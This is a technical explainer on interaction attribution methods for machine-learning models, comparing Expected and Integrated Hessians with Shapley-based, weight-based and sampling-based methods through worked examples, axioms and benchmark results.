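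The pattern could also be partly noise, because if calcified vessels were equally common in both sexes, only about 21 women in the dataset would have exactly one such vessel. The network also learned that patients without chest pain were more likely to have heart disease than patients with typical heart-related pain. Janizek and colleagues suspect an encoding problem or bias in the data. An explanation method should reveal such a pattern, but its scores don't show whether the pattern is medically sound.

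### Pulsar detection

The second EH case has far more data and lets the reader compare the scores with the examples. The task is to decide whether a radio signal comes from a pulsar (a rotating star that emits regular pulses) or from interference. The data contain 1,639 pulsars and 16,259 cases of interference. The eight features are the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the pulse's shape and of a curve that shows how much the signal improves after a correction for its journey through space.

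Janizek and colleagues trained a small SoftPlus network on 14,318 of the signals. It classified 98% of the remaining 3,580 correctly, compared with 92% for labelling everything as interference, and found 86% of the pulsars.

The kurtosis of the pulse shape separates pulsars from interference well on its own. The standard deviation of the correction curve is less useful, except where the kurtosis is roughly between 0 and 2. In that range, the training data have a cluster of interference signals with standard deviations below 40, so a higher standard deviation suggests a pulsar. The EH scores for the two features peak in the same range, for signals with high standard deviations.

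This agreement is better evidence than a plausible medical story, because anyone can see the pattern in the data without using the network. But it covers only one pair of features and was checked only by eye. If the scores explain the predicted probability rather than the logit, the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A model whose logit adds the two features would be nearly certain at very low or very high kurtosis, so the standard deviation could change its probability only at intermediate kurtosis. Repeating the calculation on the logit would show whether the network learned more than a sum of the two features.

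### Checking a pattern beyond one network

EH is meant to describe the trained network, so a correct score can still reflect noise in the training data. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) point out that a fitted model has some interaction for nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none. To address this, they train two models of the same kind on separate parts of the data and check whether the second reproduces the interactions of the first.

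For each pair of features, a table lists the average predictions, with the values of one feature as rows and the values of the other as columns. Subtracting each cell's row mean and column mean, then adding back the overall mean, removes the separate effects of the two features. In French motor insurance data, the strongest pair was vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of that pair's pattern.

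Gao and Sun use predictions rather than derivatives, but the same idea works with EH. One can train two networks on separate halves of the data and compare their plots. The heart disease finding would be more convincing if it appeared in both plots, though each half would have only about 48 women. Gao and Sun also prove that two models can share a faint pattern that comes from the learning algorithm, so they require a pattern to reach a minimum size as well as appear in both models.

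Independent measurements provide an even better check. In a study of leukaemia cells, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 tests of drug pairs and found a strong negative IH interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. They used measurements of each drug alone, withheld from the network, to calculate whether the pair worked better or worse together than expected. The IH scores were higher for samples in which the drugs reinforced each other (p = 0.0002). This is their strongest case on real data, though it tests only one drug pair.

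### The diagonal is not the effect of one feature

Janizek and colleagues interpret a diagonal entry as the feature's main effect, meaning the part of its attribution left after subtracting its interactions with all other features. Each row sums to the feature's attribution, so subtracting the interactions does give the diagonal entry. But that entry usually still contains part of the interactions.

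For f = x₁·x₂ at (3, 4) with a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians (IH) puts 3 in each of the four matrix entries. This leakage places half of the output of 12 on the diagonal, even though changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0.

IH can also understate the effect a feature has on its own. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ computes XOR for features that are 0 or 1. At (1, 1), each feature alone raises the output by 1, and their joint effect is −2. IH gives 0.5 to each feature with itself and −0.5 to each off-diagonal entry. The trained XOR network also had diagonal and off-diagonal scores of equal size and opposite sign, so its diagonal scores of 5.48 probably understate what each feature does alone.

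*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) reports leakage in a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract whole numbers. A minus sign should have an effect only in combination with the number that follows it, but IH still gave the sign its own score.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the objection as an axiom that IH violates. If a function is a pure interaction of two features, meaning that it is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline, the pair should receive the whole score.

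### The rule for products of powers

The amount that leaks depends on the shape of the interaction, and we can calculate it exactly for products of powers. Let uᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and let f be the product of the uᵢ, each raised to a power mᵢ. Let n be the sum of the exponents mᵢ and P the value of f at the explained input.

At position α on the path, every distance is α times its full length. The slope in feature i, multiplied by uᵢ, is therefore mᵢ·αⁿ⁻¹·P. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives the integrated gradients (IG) score:

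IGᵢ = (mᵢ/n) × P

As a function of the input, this score is the original product multiplied by the constant mᵢ/n. Applying IG again multiplies it by mⱼ/n:

IHᵢⱼ = (mᵢ·mⱼ/n²) × P

The rule also applies to the diagonal entries, where j = i. For x₁·x₂, both exponents are 1 and n is 2, so each entry is a quarter of the product. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, the diagonal entries sum to 98% of the output, even though this function is also a pure interaction.

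The function f = x₁ + x₁·x₂² mixes a separate effect with an interaction. Call the interaction term I = x₁·x₂². Its exponents are 1 and 2, so n is 3. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

- x₁ with itself: x₁ + I/9
- x₂ with itself: 4I/9
- x₁ with x₂, in each of the two entries: 2I/9

At (1, 3), the output is 10, of which x₁ contributes 1 and I contributes 9. IH assigns 2 to x₁ with itself, 4 to x₂ with itself, and 2 to each off-diagonal entry. The largest score is therefore for x₂ with itself, even though x₂ has no effect on the output when x₁ is zero.

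The rule extends to many smooth networks. If a function equals its Taylor series around the baseline, it is a sum of such products, and its IH matrix is the sum of their matrices. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that linearity, a continuity condition and this rule completely determine IH for these functions.

Off-diagonal scores can therefore mislead too. With two features, the two off-diagonal entries together receive at most half of any product, and less when the exponents are unequal, so a ranking of pairs favours interactions with similar exponents. The scores can also have the wrong sign. For x₁x₂ − 1.2·x₁³x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the joint effect is −0.2, but each off-diagonal entry is +0.025 because the rule gives them a smaller share of the negative term than of the positive one.

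### Scores without leakage between pairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two repairs. The simpler one calculates the effects of single features and pairs directly, by switching one or two features from the baseline to their input values and evaluating the model. It applies IH only to the remainder, which comes from interactions among three or more features. This method assigns all of x₁x₂ to the pair, but it still assigns a ninth of x₁x₂x₃ to each diagonal entry.

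The other repair, called Sum of Powers, keeps the diagonal free of all interactions. A feature's own score is its separate effect. A pair gets its full joint effect, plus a share of larger interactions that include both features. If a product contains s features, with s above 2, the pair i and j gets

(mᵢ + mⱼ) / (n(s − 1)) × P

For x₁x₂x₃, Sum of Powers gives each of the three pairs a third. It also distinguishes the two three-feature functions that had identical IH matrices earlier. Every diagonal score is zero for the product and −1/9 for the other function.

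Baniecki and colleagues compute directional interaction scores with a method called the Metagame. To measure how x₂ influences the attribution of x₁, they keep x₁ at its input value and compare x₁'s attribution when x₂ is at its input value with x₁'s attribution when x₂ is at the baseline. When there are other features, they average this change over different sets of them using a Shapley value. A feature's own score is its attribution when all other features are at the baseline. The method works with any attribution that can be computed when some features are at the baseline.

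The table compares the methods for f = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (1, 3), with IG as the attribution in the Metagame:

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Effect of x₂ on x₁'s score | Effect of x₁ on x₂'s score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum of Powers | 1 | 0 | 9 for the pair | | 10 |
| Metagame with IG | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Baniecki and colleagues prove that a pair's two directional scores always add up to its Sum of Powers score. The direction does not imply causation. Here x₂'s score changes by 6 and x₁'s by 3 because IG splits the product in proportion to the exponents, which are 2 for x₂ and 1 for x₁.

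Both methods need much more computation than IH when there are many features. With 13 features, an exact calculation needs IG scores for up to 8,192 combinations, in which each feature takes either its baseline or its input value. Baniecki and colleagues calculate the Shapley values exactly for fewer than 20 features and otherwise estimate them from samples. The combinations also create inputs that may not occur in real data, such as one patient's age with another's test results. The theory assumes masking with a baseline, and the tests on language models cover only a small set of prompts.

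Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do not expect any single method to be best. Someone looking for strong pairs may want all larger interactions to be assigned to pairs, as in Sum of Powers, while someone studying effects of every size may not.

### How the background changes the diagonal

With EH, leakage happens separately for each baseline before the scores are averaged, and the result can have the wrong sign, as in the eight-point example with f = x₁·x₂ and the input (2, 1).

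If x₁ changes from its baseline value to 2 while x₂ keeps its baseline value, the output averages zero, because x₂ averages zero over the background. The baseline outputs average 0.5, so changing x₁ alone lowers the output by 0.5 on average. But the EH entry for x₁ with itself is +0.125. The two values differ by 0.625, which is a quarter of the average joint effect of 2.5.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair in total | Sum |
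|---|---|---|---|---|
| EH | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Sum of Powers, averaged over baselines | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtracting row and column means | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last row uses Gao and Sun's subtraction, which removes each feature's average effect over all values of the other feature. Here both averages are zero. The row's scores sum to 2 rather than 1.5 because this method compares the output with its average over independent combinations of the two features. So even without leakage, a "main effect" depends on whether the other feature stays at a baseline value or varies over the data, and any report of one should state which definition it uses.

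### What the matrix guarantees

Each row of the matrix still sums to that feature's attribution, so the matrix divides up scores that people already use without changing them. Baniecki and colleagues show that IH shares this property with Sum of Powers and their own method, if one counts each direction of a pair separately. The property is therefore a reason to trust the totals, but it doesn't favor IH's way of dividing them.

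Leakage also goes in only one direction, from interactions onto the diagonal. Butler and colleagues show that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, every off-diagonal entry is zero and each diagonal entry equals the change in that feature's function. This holds for every baseline, so it also holds for EH. Correlated features in the background can change the size of an existing interaction score, but they cannot create a nonzero score in an additive model.

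If an off-diagonal entry is clearly larger than its sampling error, those two features interact in the smooth network. A diagonal entry is best described simply as the part of a feature's attribution that the method assigns to the feature itself.

A feature's effect on its own is easier to measure by testing the model directly, which means changing only that feature to its input value in each baseline and averaging the changes in output. With 13 features and 200 baselines, this takes 2,800 evaluations of the network, including one for each unchanged baseline, and no derivatives. Measuring the joint effect of a pair takes one more evaluation per baseline, with both features changed.

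## Comparison with other interaction methods

Expected Hessians (EH) is one of many methods for measuring interactions between features. Some of the others also use second derivatives, some switch features between their baseline and input values, and some infer interactions from the network's weights. Nearly all published comparisons test Integrated Hessians (IH), the single-baseline version of EH, so their results apply to EH only indirectly.

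### The Hessian at the explained input

The simplest alternative is the input Hessian, which takes the mixed derivatives at the input being explained, without a path or baseline. It needs one Hessian per prediction, while EH needs one per draw. But it only describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it misses interactions wherever the output is flat.

The XOR network of Janizek and colleagues has this problem. Its output is flat around each of the four combinations of the two features, so the input Hessian is zero there. When both features are on, IH gives their interaction a score of −5.48, because the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the region where the output changes. The input Hessian fails because the network is flat at these points, not because of XOR itself, since the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the same pattern of outputs and has a mixed derivative of −2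 everywhere.

Near a flat region, the input Hessian can have the wrong sign. For example, f = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5))) is a smooth version of "both features must be on". Its output is 0.99 when both are on, 0.01 when one is on and practically 0 when neither is, so the joint effect is about +0.98. The mixed derivative at (1, 1) is −0.66 because the curve is already levelling off there. IH with a zero baseline gives +0.17, which has the correct sign.

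The input Hessian also depends on the features' units, because its entries are changes in output per unit of one feature per unit of the other. Multiplying each entry by the two features' distances from a baseline removes this dependence, but the result still describes the network at only one point.

### Hessians averaged over a dataset

Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, look for pairs that interact across a whole dataset. They compute the input Hessian at every example and combine the results. If H(x) is the mixed derivative of two features at example x, their three scores are:

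- **Expected absolute Hessian:** the mean of |H(x)| over all examples.
- **Absolute expected Hessian:** the absolute value of the mean of H(x).
- **Group Expected Hessian:** split the examples into M groups, take the absolute value of the mean of H(x) in each group, and average these values, weighted by group size.

The mixed derivative of f = ½x₁²x₂ is x₁. If x₁ is 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half, the expected absolute Hessian is 1 and the absolute expected Hessian is 0. The group version gives 1 if the two groups separate the positive from the negative values of x₁, and 0 if both groups contain an equal mix.

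The expected absolute Hessian therefore misses the fewest interactions, but it reports many false ones because it adds up the small random errors that any trained network has. In the absolute expected Hessian, those errors cancel, but so does any real interaction that changes sign between examples. The group version is a compromise that equals the absolute expected Hessian when there is one group and the expected absolute Hessian when each example has its own group. Cui and colleagues form the groups with k-means, which clusters nearby examples, and increase the number of groups, M, until the ranking of the pairs stops changing.

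Cui and colleagues also measure uncertainty with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. They approximate this distribution by leaving dropout on while they compute the scores, so each run uses a slightly different network. They count a pair as significant if the interval of two standard deviations around its mean score excludes zero. A separate linear part of the model captures the features' main effects, leaving the network to model mainly interactions.

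To measure false positives, they shuffled the outcomes of three datasets 500 times, which removes every real interaction. The table shows the share of pairs that still came out as significant, where about 0.05 is the target:

| Dataset | Absolute expected | Group | Expected absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.015 | 0.097 | 1.000 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.210 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.089 |

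The expected absolute Hessian marked every pair in the housing data as significant. An average of absolute values cannot be negative, so noise pushes it above zero, and an interval around it easily excludes zero. The group version has a weaker form of the same bias, and its rate on the housing data is nearly twice the target.

On the unshuffled rental data, the absolute expected Hessian could not detect the interaction between the hour and working days, but the group version ranked it first. In simulations with eight features and seven interacting pairs, the group version found the true pairs at higher noise levels than three other methods did. It did worse than two of those methods on the energy data, which have only about 600 examples, too few to train a good network.

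Cui and colleagues also state that if the true function and the model have bounded slopes, the error in the group scores is at most proportional to the prediction error. This cannot hold with one example per group, because adding 0.0001·sin(100x₁)·sin(100x₂) to a model changes its output by at most 0.0001 but its mixed derivative by up to 1. Averaging over large groups cancels such oscillations, which is another reason to use few groups.

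Despite the similar name, Group Expected Hessian is very different from Expected Hessians (EH). Unlike Group Expected Hessian, EH explains one prediction, follows paths from many baselines, multiplies by the features' distances from each baseline, and keeps the sign. "Expected" refers to an average over baselines and positions along the paths in EH, but to an average over examples in Group Expected Hessian. Only EH's scores add up to a difference in output. Grouping could still help with EH, since averaging signed EH scores within clusters of similar examples would lose fewer interactions than averaging over the whole dataset.

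### Groups of pixels

H-Sets, the image method by Mehrotra and colleagues, uses input Hessians only to find groups of pixels. Each group grows from a pixel with a high integrated gradients (IG) score inside a region outlined by a segmentation model. On ImageNet, the default is five groups of up to 2,000 pixels each. The threshold for adding a pixel, 0.5, applies to the second derivative, not its absolute value, so strongly negative interactions never add pixels to a group.

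Mehrotra and colleagues compute each group's path-based score by adding up the scores of random subgroups, so it measures the group's whole contribution. They present it as a Harsanyi dividend, but that quantity from game theory isolates a group's joint effect by subtracting what its smaller subgroups contribute, and their formula subtracts nothing. They also state that the scores sum to at most the change in output. This fails whenever the output is lower for the image than for the baseline, because the scores are sums of absolute values and can't be negative.

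The faithfulness test replaced the top-ranked pixels and measured how quickly accuracy fell, with a faster fall giving a higher score. On ImageNet, H-Sets scored 0.26 to 0.38 across four networks, compared with 0.06 to 0.30 for IG. The gap was smaller on photographs of birds, where H-Sets scored 0.60 to 0.65 and IG scored 0.56 to 0.61. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, and IG took at most 0.3 seconds.

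The role of the Hessian in this result is unclear. When the groups started from random pixels, the scores on the bird photographs fell to between 0.49 and 0.57, below plain IG on three of the four networks. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the score on the one network tested. Much of the gain may therefore come from the IG starting points and drawing compact regions.

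### Switching features on and off

Shapley-based methods need no derivatives, so they also work on ReLU networks, decision trees and models whose output jumps. Let f(S) be the output when the features in set S have their input values and the others have their baseline values. The joint effect of features i and j in the context S is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

The Shapley Interaction Index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999, averages Δᵢⱼ(S) over contexts. It gives every size of S from 0 to d − 2 the same total weight and treats all sets of one size equally. The Shapley-Taylor Interaction Index uses random orders. For each order, it switches features on one at a time until it reaches i or j, and measures the pair's joint effect at that point, so small contexts get more weight. Its score for a single feature is that feature's effect when all the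 others are at the baseline.

For the function x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁ and x₂ have a joint effect of 1 when x₃ = 1 and 0 when x₃ = 0. The Shapley Interaction Index weights these two cases equally and gives each pair ½, so the three pairs alone sum to 1.5, more than the output of 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single feature 0, so its values sum to 1.

With only two features, the empty set is the only context, so both indices give the pair its whole joint effect. In the eight-point example, this effect averages 2.5 over the baselines, twice the pair's total of 1.25 under EH.

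Baniecki and colleagues proved that a feature's own Shapley-Taylor score plus half the sum of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. For x₁x₂x₃, each feature gets 0 + ½(⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓. Shapley-Taylor therefore splits up a familiar attribution, as IH does, although Janizek and colleagues had written that it provides no link between interaction scores and feature attributions.

A third index, Faith-Shap, assigns scores to single features and pairs so that their sums match the model's outputs as closely as possible across all sets of features. *TT-FSI* (2026), which proposes a faster way to compute Faith-Shap, calls it the only faithful index in this sense. The shapiq library computes many of these indices, exactly or approximately.

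*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off, and neither EH nor any of these scores distinguishes the two cases. For example, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ describes two alarms, either of which is enough, while x₁ − x₁x₂ describes an alarm and a mute button. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, both functions have a joint effect of −1, and IH gives −¼ to each off-diagonal entry. The features' separate effects do distinguish them, since they are 1 and 1 for the two alarms but 1 and 0 for the alarm and the button.

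*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces ArchDetect, which saves computation by measuring a pair's joint effect in only two contexts, once with all other features at their baseline values and once with all of them at their input values. It divides each measurement by the sizes of the changes in the two features, squares both results and averages them. Reusing outputs between pairs brings the total to d² + d + 2 evaluations for d features, or 184 for 13 features. Squaring removes the sign, but a user can keep the two unsquared effects.

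ArchDetect misses interactions that appear only when some of the other features are at their input values and the rest are at their baseline values. For x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄) at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x₁ and x₂ interact only when x₃ is 1 and x₄ is 0. ArchDetect tests the pair with x₃ and x₄ both at 1 or both at 0, so it gives the pair zero, while the Shapley Interaction Index gives it 1/6 and IH gives it 0.05 in each entry. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare, because a baseline such as a blank word should not interact with real words.

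### Reading the network's weights

Neural Interaction Detection detects interactions between features that have large weights into the same unit of the first hidden layer, when that unit is also strongly connected to the output. It takes almost no time once the network is trained, but it gives a single ranking of interactions for the whole model and works only on fully connected networks.

Its scores also depend on how a network computes its function. If two features always lie between 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100) never switches off and simply adds them. The method still reports an interaction, because both features have large weights into the unit. A network that passes each feature through its own unit can compute the same function, but the method finds no interaction in it.

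Contextual Decomposition splits the output of every layer into a part due to a chosen group of features and a part due to everything else. The group's score is its part of the final layer's output. Each type of layer needs its own splitting rule, and the rule for the constants added inside each layer is partly arbitrary, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Janizek and colleagues knew of no version for transformers in 2021, but a survey by Tsang and colleagues from the same year mentions a sampling variant that other researchers had applied to BERT, a transformer for text.

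The table compares the methods' computation and completeness, where k is the number of draws. The last column shows each pair's total score for x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline for methods that use one.

| Method | Cost of scoring all pairs | Scores sum to the change in output | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IH and EH | k·d Hessian-vector products | Yes | 2/9 |
| Input Hessian | d Hessian-vector products | No | 1 |
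| Group Expected Hessian | d products per example and sampled network | No | Depends on the data |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 2ᵈ evaluations, or sampling | No | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2ᵈ evaluations, or sampling | Yes | 1/3 |
| ArchDetect | About d² evaluations | No | 1/2 |
| Contextual Decomposition | On the order of d² passes | No | Depends on the weights |
| Neural Interaction Detection | Reads the weights once | No | Depends on the weights |

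Published tables disagree about which axioms the Shapley-Taylor index satisfies. In their survey, Tsang and colleagues mark it as failing linearity and symmetry, while Janizek and colleagues mark it as satisfying both. Janizek and colleagues are right. The index is linear because it is a weighted sum of outputs, and symmetric because its random orders treat all features alike.

### Tests of accuracy

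Janizek and colleagues used a version of remove-and-retrain to test whether IH finds known interactions. Their data had ten independent standard normal features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pair terms. They repeated the test with five kinds of term: tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), the product, the maximum and the minimum. A ReLU network with three layers of 64 units explained over 99% of the variance.

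The test changes the outcome rather than deleting features, because deleting two features would remove their separate effects along with their interaction. For each example, it multiplies the term for a method's highest-ranked pair by random noise and retrains the network. It then repeats this for each following pair in the ranking. The error grows faster when the ranking is better.

IH outperformed ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection, Contextual Decomposition and the input Hessian on all five kinds of term. It performed about as well as the two Shapley indices, which Janizek and colleagues estimated by sampling. It also passed two sanity checks, which test whether randomising the network or its training data changes the scores.

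The experiment's design explains part of this success. The noise multiplies a whole term, so the best ranking orders pairs by the size of their terms, which is |w·xᵢ·xⱼ| for a product with weight w. IH with a zero baseline gives a quarter of w·xᵢ·xⱼ, which ranks the pairs perfectly, but the input Hessian gives w regardless of the feature values. Multiplying the input Hessian by xᵢxⱼ would make it just as good here, without integrating along a path. Neural Interaction Detection is also at a disadvantage because it must use the same ranking for every example.

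The test also measures more than interactions, because a term such as tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) contains effects of each feature alone, and the noise destroys those as well. The data have no correlated features or interactions among three or more features, so the test omits the cases where IH's scores are hardest to interpret.

Tsang and colleagues ran a different test, using four functions of 40 features. They scored how well each method separated interacting from non-interacting pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a function made of products and single features, IH, ArchDetect and both Shapley indices scored 1, and Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.94. The other three functions jump when a set of features all have particular values, so IH does not apply. ArchDetect scored 1 on each of these, while the Shapley Interaction Index scored about 0.5.

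ArchDetect's creators chose these functions to suit its two contexts. The index's poor result also seems to come from sampling rather than from its definition. One function jumps by 2 when 20 particular features are all on. The exact index gives each pair of those features at least 2/19, and it gives 0 to pairs that don't interact. A random context rarely contains the other 18 features, so a sampled estimate almost always misses the jump.

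A newer comparison by Gao and Sun suggests that ranking pairs well does not require derivatives. They measured the share of true interactions each method placed among its top 15 pairs. On the same ensembles of decision trees, their prediction-based score found 88% and TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for trees, found 87%. Friedman's H² found only 48%, because it divides the size of an interaction by the total variation due to the two features, which can give a true interaction a low score when the separate effects are strong. These rankings are for whole tree models, so they do not show how accurate IH is on neural networks.

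None of these tests included Expected Hessians. The closest evidence comes from Janizek and colleagues, who compared four choices of baseline and found that averaging over many baselines improved the detection of products.

### Tests of speed

Janizek and colleagues timed how long each method took to score all pairs of features for 1,000 examples, using networks with five layers of 128 SoftPlus units. As the number of features grew from 5 to 500, IH became faster than several heuristic methods, helped by parallel computation. With 500 features, a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index could not finish, and they estimated that it would have taken about 1,000 hours. These results should roughly apply to EH, which also needs one Hessian per draw, but the networks tested were small.

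The 1,000-hour figure is for a slow estimator that samples each pair of features separately. With 500 features there are 124,750 pairs, so at 200 samples per pair and four model evaluations per sample, explaining one prediction takes about 100 million evaluations. Newer estimators use each evaluation to estimate every pair's interaction.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which evaluates the model on a sample of feature sets and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's output from which features are present. It then computes the trees' interactions exactly, which takes little time because two features can interact in a tree only if they appear on the same path from the root to a leaf. A final step can estimate and correct the error introduced by using the trees in place of the model.

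Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best estimators with both small and large numbers of evaluations, and it remained usable with thousands of features. The correction helped mainly with few features. Its noise grows with the number of features, so Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 features or when the number of evaluations is very large.

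One ProxySHAP explanation of an image-and-text model used 2,048 evaluations, whereas IH with 500 features and 200 points on the path needs 100,000 Hessian-vector products per prediction. The comparison is not exact, because training the trees takes time and 2,048 evaluations may be too few for some models. Still, the 2021 result no longer shows that Shapley interactions are impractical with hundreds of features. The benchmark compares ProxySHAP with other estimators of the same indices, so a direct comparison with IH or EH is still missing.

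Even the original ranking depends on the task. Tsang and colleagues timed the methods on BERT and found that Archipelago, which combines ArchDetect with a scoring step, was faster than IH. They ran the methods serially, which removes IH's main advantage. Text also makes IH slower, because each word has hundreds of embedding coordinates, while ArchDetect replaces whole words. Computing one Hessian-vector product per word, as described earlier for EH, would narrow the gap.

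### Interaction or group contribution?

The scoring step of Archipelago, ArchAttribute, led to a dispute with Janizek and colleagues. For a group of features I, it is the change in output when the whole group moves from its baseline values to its input values while all other features stay at the baseline:

ArchAttribute(I) = f(I at its input values, the rest at baseline) − f(baseline)

Tsang and colleagues distinguish the strength of an interaction from its attribution. They argue that departures from additivity are useful for detecting an interaction but confusing as explanations. Their example is the earlier film review with four negative adjectives, where IH and Shapley-Taylor give positive scores to pairs such as "bad" and "awful". ArchAttribute gives these pairs negative scores, as most readers would expect.

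They also propose an axiom, Set Attribution. Under this axiom, if the model is x₁x₂ + x₃, the group of x₁ and x₂ should get an attribution of exactly x₁x₂. IH's off-diagonal entries don't satisfy the axiom, because IH assigns part of the product to the diagonal entries.

Janizek and colleagues reply that ArchAttribute does not measure interactions. They prove that it equals a Group Shapley value, which treats the group as a single player and measures its total contribution. Archipelago forms groups that do not interact with other features, so moving such a group to its input values changes the output by the same amount in every context. Any weighted average over contexts, including the Group Shapley value, therefore equals ArchAttribute. For this reason, they consider the published comparison with IH faulty and compare IH with ArchDetect instead.

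The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on what to call an interaction. In the earlier example, two protective factors subtract 3 points each alone but only 4 together. ArchAttribute gives the pair −4, its total contribution, while IH's score reflects the interaction effect of +2. Janizek and colleagues have the better case on terminology. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, ArchAttribute gives the pair 2 even though there is no interaction, so it needs ArchDetect to find the groups first. But Tsang and colleagues are right that many readers of an explanation want the total contribution.

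Their main experiment has the same ambiguity. On BERT, they compared each method's top and bottom 10% of scores with human ratings of how positive or negative each phrase is. The correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.13 for IH. Plain IG, which has no interaction scores, reached 0.74. The test therefore measures how well scores match a phrase's sentiment, and it would penalize a perfect measure of interaction.

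An IH matrix can also provide group contributions. If a group of features does not interact with any others, the sum of all its entries, diagonal and off-diagonal, equals the change in output that the group causes. Leakage does not affect this sum because it stays inside the group. For x₁x₂ + x₃, the four entries for x₁ and x₂ sum to x₁x₂, as Set Attribution requires. For EH, the sum equals the group's contribution averaged over the baselines.

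### Choosing a method

Expected Hessians suits a smooth network with up to a few hundred features, when someone already uses Expected Gradients and wants to know how other features affect each score. It is also a good choice when there is no natural single baseline. When there is one, Integrated Hessians gives less noisy scores for the same number of Hessians.

With about 15 features or fewer, exact Shapley-Taylor scores are often better. They separate single-feature effects from interactions, and they work on any model. For 13 features and 200 baselines, they take about 1.6 million model evaluations, which a small network can do quickly. With more features, or with decision trees and other models that have no useful derivatives, a sampled method such as ProxySHAP is the natural replacement.

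Finding which pairs of features interact across a dataset does not require explanations of single predictions. Group Expected Hessian is suitable if a Bayesian network fits the data well, and the replication test by Gao and Sun works with any type of model. Neural Interaction Detection can quickly suggest candidate pairs in a fully connected network, but another method should confirm them.

ArchAttribute is simpler than any interaction matrix for measuring the total contribution of a phrase or an image region, and it needs only two network evaluations per phrase or region. H-Sets can propose the regions if a coarse segmentation is not good enough. The input Hessian is the right tool for measuring the effect of very small changes around one input if the network is smooth, and SmoothHess is the right tool if the network has ReLU units.

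If two methods disagree about an important pair of features, one can measure the pair's joint effect directly, once with the other features at their baseline values and once with them at their input values. If the two results differ greatly, the pair's interaction depends on other features, so no single score can describe it fully.
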